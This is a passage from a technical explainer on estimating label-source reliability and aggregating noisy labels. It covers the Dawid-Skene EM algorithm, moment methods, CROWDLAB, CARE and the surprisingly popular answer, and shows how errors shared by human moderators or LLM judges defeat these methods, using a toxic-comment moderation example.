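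Tᵢₖ = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ|k) / Σ꜀ π꜀ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ|c).

The maximisation step, or M-step, then counts labels as if these probabilities were fractions of an item. A comment with a 70% chance of being toxic counts as 0.7 of a toxic comment and 0.3 of a harmless one:

θⱼ(l|k) = (sum of Tᵢₖ over the items that source j labelled l) / (sum of Tᵢₖ over all the items that source j labelled),

and πₖ is the average of Tᵢₖ over all items.

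### One iteration by hand

Three moderators, A, B and C, have labelled six comments. The first estimate of each comment's probability of being toxic is the share of moderators who labelled it toxic.

| Comment | A | B | C | Share of "toxic" votes | Probability of toxic after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | toxic | toxic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | toxic | toxic | not toxic | 0.67 | 0.90 |
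| 3 | not toxic | toxic | toxic | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 4 | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The votes already provide probabilities, so the iteration begins with the M-step. The vote shares add up to 3, so the six comments count as three toxic and three harmless ones, and the estimated share of toxic comments is one half. Moderator A marked comments 1 and 2, which count as 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 toxic comments out of 3, or 56%. A passed comments 3 to 6, which count as 0.33 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1 = 2.67 harmless comments out of 3, or 89%. The same calculation gives the estimates for B and C.

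| Moderator | Toxic comments marked toxic | Harmless comments marked not toxic | A "toxic" label multiplies the odds by | A "not toxic" label multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.89 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.4 | 0.50 |

The E-step uses the last two columns. A "toxic" label from A is five times as likely on a toxic comment (0.56) as on a harmless one (0.11), so it multiplies the odds that the comment is toxic by five. The odds start at 1 because half the comments are toxic. Comment 2 ends with odds of 5 × 3.5 × 0.5 = 8.75, a probability of 90%. Comment 3 ends with odds of 0.5 × 3.5 × 1.4 = 2.45, or 71%.

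Both comments had two "toxic" votes out of three. They now differ because one of the "toxic" votes for comment 3 came from C, who marks most comments as toxic, so that vote is weak evidence.

The careful and slur-marking moderators from the first section differ in the same way. A "toxic" label from the careful moderator multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by 19, but one from the slur-marking moderator multiplies them by only about 4. When the slur-marking moderator passes a comment, the odds fall by a factor of 38, twice the factor for the careful moderator. The model captures this asymmetry, but it applies the same factor of 4 to every comment the slur-marking moderator marks, whether or not the comment contains a slur.

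### Starting values

An EM iteration never lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit even though a better solution exists. The solution it reaches depends on the starting values. If every comment starts with the same probability of being toxic, the M-step gives each moderator the same label rates for both classes, and the next E-step returns the starting probabilities.

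*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) starts from vote shares, as in the example above. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (Liu and Wang, 2012) starts from confusion matrices in which the correct label is the most probable one. Both starting points build in the assumption that sources mostly beat chance. Starting from reversed votes would lead to the mirror solution, which has the class names swapped and exactly the same likelihood. Running EM from many starting points and keeping the best fit therefore helps with ordinary local optima but not with this ambiguity.

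In principle, moment methods avoid the search. They calculate the confusion matrices from how often labels occur together, as the three-source derivation does. That derivation could rely on pairs of sources because each source had only one unknown. With separate error rates for the two classes, three sources have six unknowns, and the share of toxic comments is a seventh. The pairs supply only six independent numbers, three for how often each source labels a comment toxic and three for how often each pair agrees. The joint table of all three sources' labels has eight cells that must add up to one, so it supplies seven independent numbers, which is just enough.

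Tensor methods arrange these three-way frequencies in a three-dimensional array, called a tensor, and split it into one component per class. In their 2024 tutorial, Ibrahim and colleagues give conditions under which this split is unique except for the order of the classes. At least three sources must label enough of the same items, and their confusion matrices must be non-singular, which for two classes means that each source's labels depend on the true class. Determining the order again requires assuming that sources tend to give the correct label.

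Three-way frequencies, however, take more labels to estimate than pairwise ones. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) showed that pairwise frequencies are enough if each class has a specialist, a source that hardly ever gives that class's label to anything else. For example, a moderator who marks only toxic comments as toxic would be a specialist in toxic comments. The specialists don't have to be identified in advance. A second version of the method relaxes this condition but needs two separate groups of sources that each cover all the classes. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) reduced this to one group, provided that the missing frequency tables for pairs of sources that never labelled the same item can be filled in.

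These results guarantee the right answer only if the Dawid-Skene model is true and the data are plentiful. Moment methods are also useful for starting EM. In one of the 2019 experiments, the sources were trained classifiers, and the task, from a dataset called Nursery, had four classes. When every classifier labelled every item, EM started from the majority vote had an error rate of 2.9%. When each classifier labelled a random half of the items, the error rate rose to 66.5%, although the majority vote itself was wrong on only 4.8%. EM started from the pairwise method was wrong on 4.4%. The 66.5% error rate is odd given such an accurate start, and a detail of the implementation may be partly responsible. On data from human workers, who also each labelled only some of the items, EM started from the majority vote worked well.

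### Too few labels

In the six-comment example, the model is too flexible for the data. If the iterations continue, the estimated probability that comment 3 is toxic stays near 70% for several rounds, drops below 50% at about the eleventh, and ends near zero. Moderator A's estimated error rate is then zero for both classes, and the estimate for comment 3 contradicts the two moderators who called it toxic.

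The evidence for this is very weak. A rival solution, in which B is the perfect moderator and comment 3 is toxic, has a likelihood only 1.2 times lower. The model fits seven free parameters to only six comments. EM assigns near-certainty to its label for comment 3 because it treats the estimated confusion matrices as exact.

Liu and Wang faced the same problem at a search engine company, where trained judges graded how relevant web pages were to queries. Their test set had 6,008 ratings by 148 judges on a five-point scale. With a separate confusion matrix for each judge, the Dawid-Skene model has 2,964 free parameters, or about one for every two ratings. Using one matrix for all the judges reduces this to 24, but hides the differences between judges that the company wanted to find. Liu and Wang compromised by using shrinkage, which gives each judge a separate matrix but pulls it towards a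 common pattern in which the correct grade is the most likely. The pull is stronger for judges who have given few ratings.

As ratings per page became scarcer, the plain model lost the most accuracy, while the version with shrinkage lost little even with five ratings per page. Majority voting did nearly as well as shrinkage when both methods started with no record of the judges, which Liu and Wang attribute to the judges' training. Shrinkage had a much clearer advantage when the methods could use confusion matrices estimated from earlier pages. The beta priors of Raykar and colleagues work similarly. They are equivalent to adding a few imaginary comments to each moderator's record, so that a short run of correct labels no longer produces an estimated error rate of zero.

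### Using the content of the items

The Dawid-Skene model uses only the labels, not the content of the items, so it cannot use the labels on one comment to help infer the label of a nearly identical one. Raykar and colleagues added the content by training a classifier inside the EM loop. They worked with medical images, for which a definite answer often requires a biopsy, so the training labels come from several radiologists who disagree.

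Their change to the algorithm is small. The E-step uses the classifier's prediction for each item instead of the overall share πₖ. The M-step re-estimates each source's error rates as before and also retrains the classifier on the new probabilities. If the classifier gave comment 3 only a 10% chance of being toxic from its text, the comment's odds of being toxic would fall from 2.45 to 0.27, a probability of 21%. Any classifier that accepts probabilities as labels works, including a language model during fine-tuning. If the classifier doesn't accept them, the team can copy each item and label the copies in proportion to the probabilities. For an item with an 80% probability of being toxic, eight copies could be labelled "toxic" and two "not toxic".

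In Raykar and colleagues' experiments, learning the classifier and the true labels together worked better than first estimating the labels and then training on them. However, the classifier is trained on the same labels it is used to evaluate. If most moderators follow the slur rule, the classifier will learn it too, and its predictions will then lower the estimated reliability of the moderators who don't.

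Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, proposed a simpler method with no loop. It takes a classifier that somebody has already trained, for instance on majority-vote labels, and averages its prediction with the annotators' labels. The classifier has to predict each item without having trained on it. The weight of annotator j is

wⱼ = 1 − (1 − sⱼ) / (1 − m),

where sⱼ is how often the annotator agrees with others on the same items, and m is how often the most common label of all would match the consensus. If m is 60%, an annotator who agrees with colleagues 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.75, one who agrees 70% of the time gets 0.25, and one who agrees 60% of the time gets nothing. The classifier's weight has the same form, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

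Suppose the classifier is 85% accurate against the consensus and comments have two labels on average, which gives the classifier a weight of 0.88. It rates a comment 20% likely to be toxic, but the comment's only annotator, whose weight is 0.25, marked it toxic. If a typical label matches the consensus 85% of the time, the combined probability is (0.88 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.85) / (0.88 + 0.25), or about 34%, so the comment stays up. The method estimates only one number per annotator, so having few labels from an annotator does less harm. But all the weights are based on agreement, so an annotator who is right when everyone else is wrong will lose influence.

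Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on 10,000 images labelled by human annotators, chosen starting with the least accurate. They compared how well different methods identified the images on which the majority vote was wrong. With a weaker classifier, the 100 labels that CROWDLAB rated least reliable contained 17.8 times as many errors as a random sample would. With a stronger classifier, they contained 20.9 times as many. The corresponding figures for the Dawid-Skene model were 13.3 and 14.6. A score based on the classifier alone, which ignored the individual annotators, did better than CROWDLAB, with 19.2 and 21.9. CROWDLAB did best when the list was extended to 500 labels.

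### Difficult items and guesses

In all these models a source is equally reliable on every item of a class. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, drops this assumption. Its name stands for "generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties", and it gives the probability that source j labels item i correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼbᵢ)),

where aⱼ is the source's ability and bᵢ measures how easy the item is. A moderator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a comment with an ease of 1, but only 62% of the time if the ease is 0.25. As the ease approaches zero, everyone approaches 50%. An inverted source has a negative ability.

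GLAD suits comments that are hard for everybody, such as sarcastic ones, but not the slur rule. Ease cannot be negative in GLAD, so a moderator who is good on the whole has at least an even chance of labeling any comment correctly under the model. But a moderator who follows the slur rule is certain to mislabel a harmless comment that quotes a slur.

MACE, which Hovy and colleagues proposed in 2013, assumes that a source either gives the true label for an item or guesses without regard to the item. Suppose a moderator gives the true label with probability c and otherwise answers "toxic" with probability g. The moderator then marks toxic comments as toxic at a rate of c + (1 − c)g, and harmless ones at a rate of (1 − c)g. The difference between the two rates is c, whatever the value of g. In the three-source example, where guesses are split evenly between the two labels, c equals q. The 90%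 moderator knows the answer 80% of the time and guesses right on half of the rest. Since c is a probability and can't be negative, MACE can't represent an inverted source.

In *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019) extended this model by training a neural network to predict from an item's content whether a given annotator will be reliable on it. They tested it partly on simulated specialists, who were always right about one class and, on the rest, had a 65% chance of giving the correct label or else chose at random. The network could in principle learn that one moderator is unreliable on comments with slurs. But the model would treat the moderator's labels on these comments as random guesses, although the moderator labels them all "toxic". The extra flexibility also makes the model harder to train from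 scratch, so they first train it on labels from majority voting or the Dawid-Skene model.

### Random sources and inverted ones

A team with a confusion matrix for each source may want to decide which sources to stop paying. Accuracy is a poor guide because it depends on how common each class is. If 95% of comments on a platform are harmless, a moderator who approves everything without reading is 95% accurate.

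The spammer score from the first section, (α + β − 1)², is zero for this moderator and for anyone who guesses, but high for an inverted source. The quantity inside the square is the same as c in MACE, except that it can be negative.

Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, extended the score to any number of classes K. A source that guesses has the same distribution of labels whatever the true class, so all the rows of its confusion matrix are identical. The score adds up the squared differences between rows:

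S = (1 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ (θ(l|c) − θ(l|c′))²,

where the sum covers every pair of classes c and c′ and every label l. It is 0 if all the rows are the same and 1 for a perfect source. A source that always calls class 1 "2", class 2 "3" and class 3 "1" is never right, and it also scores 1, because anyone who knows its habit can recover the truth.

The score can be estimated more safely than accuracy without reference answers, because moving to the mirror solution changes the sign of α + β − 1 but not its square. So the labels can show how informative a source is even without outside evidence of whether it is right or inverted. Once that is known, the Dawid-Skene model automatically reverses an inverted source's labels.

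In the six-comment example, the first M-step gives A a score of 0.20, B 0.31 and C 0.05, so C is the closest to guessing. The slur-marking moderator from the first section scores 0.55, compared with 0.81 for the careful one. Neither the score nor the confusion matrix it comes from reveals the slur rule.

### How much the methods gain

Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues compared many of these methods on five datasets labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The datasets range from Bluebird, with 108 items and 39 workers, to TREC, with 19,033 items and 762 workers. The figures are the percentage of final labels that differ from the reference labels.

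| Method | TREC | Bluebird | RTE | Web | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.9 | 21.3 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 17.9 |
| Dawid-Skene, started from majority vote | 30.0 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Dawid-Skene, started from a tensor method | 29.6 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 17.8 |
| Pairwise moment method | 29.2 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 14.6 | 15.5 |

Most of the gain over the majority vote comes from estimating reliability at all. The Dawid-Skene model with its standard initialization beat the majority vote on every dataset, by 2 to 11 percentage points. The pairwise method improved on that by less than 1.5 points on each dataset, and the difference on Bluebird was a single image. It took nine minutes on TREC, compared with three seconds for the standard version.

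Methods with a simpler model of the worker did less well. One, which assumes that each worker has a single accuracy and that every worker labels every item, had an error rate of 49% on RTE, a two-class task on which the majority vote had an error rate of 10%. Minimax entropy, a more flexible method that uses a confusion matrix for each item as well as for each worker, had the lowest error rates on Bluebird (8.3%) and Web (11.5%). Its result on TREC is unclear because the 2019 paper gives an error rate of 91.6%, while the 2024 tutorial by Ibrahim and colleagues reprints the comparison with a rate of 30.9%.

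## Why do the estimates fail when sources share a mistake?

The methods in the previous section infer accuracy from agreement, on the assumption that independent sources agree mainly because they are right. Sources that share a mistake also agree, and the formulas count this agreement as evidence of accuracy, which can reverse the ranking of the sources.

### An inverted ranking

Suppose sources A and B give identical labels on a two-class task and are both wrong on 30% of items, while C is always right. A and B agree on every item, and each of them agrees with C on 70%. With q = 2 × accuracy − 1, as before, the three-source formula gives

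- q_A q_B = 2 × 1.00 − 1 = 1
- q_A q_C = 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.4
- q_B q_C = 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.4

So q_A² = 1 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which makes q_A and q_B equal to 1 and q_C equal to 0.4. The formula gives accuracies of 100% for A and B and 70% for C, the reverse of the truth. C would have no effect on a weighted vote based on these estimates.

More labels would not reveal the mistake, because the false solution fits the data perfectly. The true accuracies do not fit a model that assumes conditional independence, because two sources that were each right on 70% of items and erred independently would agree on only 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). Assuming that sources mostly beat chance doesn't help, since all three beat chance in both solutions.

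Identical sources are an extreme case, but the slur rule has the same effect. With the error rates from the first section, two slur-marking moderators agree with each other on 94.3% of comments, and each agrees with a careful moderator on 83.3%.

| Moderator | True accuracy | Estimate if errors were independent | Estimate with the shared slur rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each slur-marking moderator | 87% | 89% | 97% |
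| Careful moderator | 95% | 93% | 85% |

In the third column, everyone's error rates are unchanged, but the two slur-marking moderators' errors fall on unrelated comments. The formula then ranks the moderators correctly, so the shared mistake alone causes the reversed ranking.

### What unlabelled answers can reveal

A cleverer statistic cannot solve the problem in general. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim at a rate of

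p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, they both accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent, but can both accept as many as 5% when their errors are correlated. Measuring the actual overlap requires knowing which claims are false. If both models accept a claim and reject its opposite, their answers would be the same whether the claim were true or false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore prove that unlabelled answers cannot determine how often models share such consistent errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about judges that give numerical scores, where finding an error common to all of them requires an outside reference or further assumptions.

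Contradictions are an exception. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", we can tell that both accepted a false claim without knowing which one it is. Counting such cases gives a minimum for shared error. On three datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that 8–37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false. Contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 2–11% was false.

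This check works better on careless sources than on mistaken ones because it counts contradictions, and a source with a consistent false belief does not contradict itself. For example, a moderator who follows the slur rule and calls a comment toxic will also deny that it is harmless.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real sources share their mistakes. The study tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three datasets of natural language inference. In two of them, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it is to choose which of two hypotheses is right. Every item had 100 human labels, and the majority label served as the reference.

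On the main dataset, MNLI, the models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes. If k sources err independently and each one's errors have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k. If every pair has correlation φ, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent sources whose average would vary by the same amount:

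n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

Adding models to the panel hardly helps, because at this level of correlation the effective number of independent votes, n, cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Panels of five of the nine models already supplied 1.96 effective votes on average. On the other two datasets, the full panel supplied 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes.

To measure how much the correlation reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel in which each model kept its own confusion matrix, estimated separately for easy, medium and hard items, but voted independently of the others. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of items, while the real panel was right on 72.0%, barely better than its best member at 71.8%.

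Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that a label was correct. All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. That is one error in every eleven items, compared with about one in 5,000 if the models had erred independently. A team that sends only disputed items to a human reviewer would miss these errors.

Better aggregation methods recovered little of the lost accuracy. On MNLI, the Dawid-Skene algorithm scored 70.7%, below the majority vote, and weighting the models by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%, even though the weights came from reference labels. Across four datasets, including one described below, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent panel. A method that chose weights from the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the majority vote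 on another.

Choosing models from different developers did not work well as a remedy in Kohli's panel. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. Part of the reason may be that good models resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models.

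Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read the models' judgments from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. A model whose errors are less correlated with another's may also be less accurate, and much of the overlap comes from how often each model errs.

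### Errors, or disagreement with a majority?

Kohli's reference labels are majority votes by human annotators. A third of the items came from those on which the annotators disagreed most, and there the majority label may be only the most popular of several defensible readings. Suppose 45 people choose "neutral", 40 choose "contradiction" and 15 choose "entailment". Nine models that answer "contradiction" then count as sharing an error, even though 40 people agree with them. Wrong answers of "contradiction" made up 51% of the confusions on items that every model got wrong, although "contradiction" was the reference label for only 16.5% of items. Part of the measured correlation therefore probably comes from the models sharing a reading of the task that differs from the human one.

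Ambiguous items are unlikely to explain all of the shared error. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still supplied only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also tested the models on RewardBench, which asks which of two responses is better and has fixed answers, and there the panel supplied 1.99 effective votes. However, its accuracy was 92.7%, against 99.5% predicted under independence, a much smaller gap than on MNLI. The MNLI gap is therefore not a reliable guide to tasks with clearer answers.

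Shared difficulty can also make independent judges look correlated, since they all make more mistakes on hard items. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains little of the correlation. Items may still be hard for models in ways that this measure misses.

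Kohli's comparison with people is less convincing. Panels of ten people supplied an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing at random from all the labels people had given each item. This favours the human panels because the random draws break any link between one person's answers on different items, and because the reference came from the same pool of labels.

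The cause of shared errors is hard to establish even with better references. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge made errors in the same places when applying scoring rubrics. It lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, unwritten conventions, shared assumptions from training and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

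### When the direction of the error is known

If a team knows which way its sources tend to err, a simple change to the voting rule can help. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that language models are too lenient when they check other models' work, and that letting a minority of judges veto an approval corrects much of this bias.

The same idea would suit the platform if it knew that six of its ten moderators followed the slur rule. It could have all ten label each comment and keep any comment that at least three marked "not toxic". With the error rates used so far, this would keep 99% of the harmless comments that quote a slur and let through only about 1% of the toxic comments without one. A majority vote would remove all the harmless comments that quote a slur. But the three-vote rule works only because four moderators still apply the policy and the platform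 already knows that the shared mistake is to mark harmless comments "toxic".

### Modelling which items mislead people

The direction of an error can also be learned from examples. *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2015) studied Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify images of galaxies as smooth, disk or artifact. The majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference label on 23% of the images.

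Their solution is to make the confusion matrix depend on the item. Software had measured 52 features of each image, such as the galaxy's size. For an image with features xᵢ whose true class is c, the model predicts how volunteers will label it with a logistic regression:

row c of the confusion matrix = softmax(xᵢΩ꜀ + ε꜀).

Ω꜀ holds the learned weights of the features, ε꜀ is a constant for each label, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add to one. This matrix describes the volunteers as a group. The fullest version of the model mixes it with a personal matrix for each volunteer, which does not depend on the features. It gives more weight to the group matrix for volunteers who have labelled few images.

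One run used 1,000 galaxies, half of which had reference labels for training. On the other half, the majority vote was right for 76% of galaxies and the model for 94%. The model corrected three quarters of the majority vote's mistakes and introduced only one new one. Having 20 volunteers label each image instead of 3 made the Dawid-Skene algorithm and several other models without item features less accurate, presumably because the extra votes increased their confidence in the shared mistake.

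The gain depends on trusted labels and on features that capture what misleads people. The features in this case were unusually good because experts had already linked three of them to the volunteers' errors and written a correction procedure by hand. The reference labels appear to be based partly on that procedure, which would make the error pattern easier for a model to recover than an unknown one.

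On the moderation platform, a feature for "contains a slur" would let the model learn that "toxic" votes on such comments are weak evidence of harm. But if every moderator followed the slur rule, they would vote the same way on a quotation and an attack, so the model could discount the votes but could not tell which comments were harmless. The people who supply the reference must also be free of the shared mistake. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that if they have the same biases as the judges, the correction will be wrong and the usual analysis will not show it.

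### Looking for hidden common factors

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to do without reference labels. They assume that judges' scores reflect both an item's true quality and hidden factors that sway several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. If the quality factor can be separated from the others, it can be used alone.

The method starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how each pair of judges is related after accounting for the others. It splits this matrix into two parts. The first has few non-zero entries, which describe direct links between particular judges. The second has low rank, meaning it is built from a few patterns, which correspond to factors that many judges share.

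The split yields several factors but does not show which one is quality. CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, assumes that quality is the factor behind the strongest shared variation. CARE-Tensor, the version for yes-or-no labels and preferences, looks for three groups of judges that are independent once quality and the hidden factor are fixed, then applies a tensor method like those in the previous section. A small set of human ratings can replace the assumption about which factor is quality.

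Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. The table shows the percentage of correct final labels on four of their datasets. The task in CivilComments is to judge toxicity, and the task in the other three is to choose the better of two responses or summaries.

| Method | CivilComments | PKU-SAFER | SHP | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1 | 69.8 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
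| Dawid-Skene | 73.5 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| CARE-SVD | 77.8 | 69.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| CARE-Tensor | 74.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all four datasets, by 3 to 21 points. CARE-SVD was the best method on CivilComments but fell 8 points below the majority vote on SHP, and a team without reference labels cannot check which version works better on its data. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, is CARE-SVD's improvement over the majority vote on a dataset of numerical ratings. Against a plain average of the scores, the reduction on that dataset was about 9%.

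Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other aggregation methods, because models from the same family are only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. That argument is weak, since the hidden factors need not follow family lines, and Kohli did not run CARE on the nine-model panel. The assumption that quality causes the strongest shared variation is a more serious concern. If most judges react to slurs more consistently than to toxicity, the strongest common factor will be the presence of a slur, and CARE-SVD will treat it as quality. The method can remove a shared bias only if that bias affects the judges' scores less than true quality does.

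### Detecting groups that err together

Some sources share mistakes because they coordinate. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for such groups in the table of agreement rates between every pair of annotators. For a task with K classes, the Dawid-Skene model describes each honest annotator with a list of K² numbers. Under this model, the agreement rate of two honest annotators is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, so the table has a simple structure however many annotators there are. Colluders agree with each other more than that structure allows, and an algorithm can use this mismatch to split the annotators into two groups.

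The method requires more than K² honest annotators, which means at least five for a two-class task and ten for three classes, so it cannot work on the example with A, B and C. The agreement rates also do not determine which group is honest, so Traganitis and Giannakis assume either that most annotators are honest or that somebody can vouch for one of them. The algorithm then combines the suspected colluders' labels into a single vote, so that a large group can no longer outvote the others through its size.

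They tested it on simulated annotators and on real datasets to which they added colluders. In one simulation, the colluders gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the right answer on the rest. As the colluders' share of the annotators grew, the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene algorithm quickly fell to 50%, the same as if it had copied their answers. The new method stayed more accurate, and with one trusted annotator it still did well even when most of the others were colluding.

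When colluders behaved like ordinary annotators on most items and coordinated on only a few, the algorithm put everyone in one group and detected no collusion. It may well miss the slur rule in the running example too, because harmless comments that quote a slur make up only 10% of all comments, and the moderators who mislabel them behave normally on the rest.

### Asking sources what others will say

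All these methods use the labels that sources give. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) also ask each person to predict how other people will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while people who answer yes mostly expect everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the share of people who actually say yes, so the method selects "no", which is more common than predicted.

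Prelec and colleagues construct idealized versions of this question and another, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), to show why predictions add information that votes and confidence lack. In their model, respondents know how common "yes" votes would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. Each respondent treats their own opinion as evidence about which answer is correct, and uses it to predict how many others will vote "yes". Averaging these predictions gives the following figures.

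| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who answer "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who answer "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions differ, so a method that also uses them can distinguish the questions. With enough ideal respondents of this kind, the surprisingly popular answer is always the one the available evidence best supports.

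Real respondents are less tidy, but the method still made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. Art professionals were reluctant to call any work expensive, so for a $100,000 piece their majority was right only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

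Whether it succeeds against a majority depends on what the minority knows about everyone else. Suppose six in ten moderators follow the slur rule, so 62% of all moderators mark a harmless quotation as toxic. The table shows three sets of predictions the moderators might make.

| Careful moderators predict | Slur-marking moderators predict | Average prediction of "toxic" | Surprisingly popular answer |
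|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 95% | 82% | Not toxic (correct) |
| 5% | 95% | 59% | Toxic (wrong) |
| 62% | 62% | 62% | Neither |

In the first row, the careful moderators know about their colleagues' rule, while the colleagues think everyone shares it. In the second row, neither side knows about the other, and the majority wins again. In the last row, everyone knows about the dispute and nobody has changed their mind, so the vote surprises no one. The method therefore works best when only the better-informed notice a gap in knowledge, and it helps much less when people openly disagree about the rule itself.

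*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models. It used past agreement to estimate how each model's answer should predict the others', instead of asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with two options and independent errors, this version was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the majority vote. This is weak evidence about the original method, because predictions calculated from the labels add no outside information.

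Ai and colleagues also devised variants that use agreement rates differently. With four strong models, the best variants beat the majority vote by about 0.5 to 1.5 points on three real datasets. Their lead was larger on four-option questions for which at least two of the models had chosen the same wrong answer, but they still got only 24.8% of these right, about the same as guessing at random, compared with 17.2% for the majority vote.

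## How should a small number of reference labels be spent?

Comparing sources with each other cannot reliably reveal a mistake that most of them share, so a platform has to buy some reference labels. Expert time is expensive, and the budget may cover only fifty comments or a few hundred. The simplest way to spend it is an audit, in which experts label a random sample of the comments a source has already labelled and the platform counts how often the two labels match.

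### What fifty checks can establish

Suppose a moderator matches the experts on 45 of 50 comments. The obvious estimate of the moderator's accuracy is 90%, but a sample this small leaves a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible accuracies:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of checks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 45 of 50 correct, it runs from 79% to 96%.

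The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 82% to 98%, which is too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that even with 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a moderator matches the experts on all 50 comments, the formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, leaving no room for error, while the Wilson interval gives 93% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 45 matches out of 50, the two cover almost the same range.

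That range includes both the 95% accuracy of the careful moderator from the first section and the 87% accuracy of the slur-marking one, so fifty checks may not be enough to tell them apart. Two hundred checks with the same success rate would narrow the range to 85–93%.

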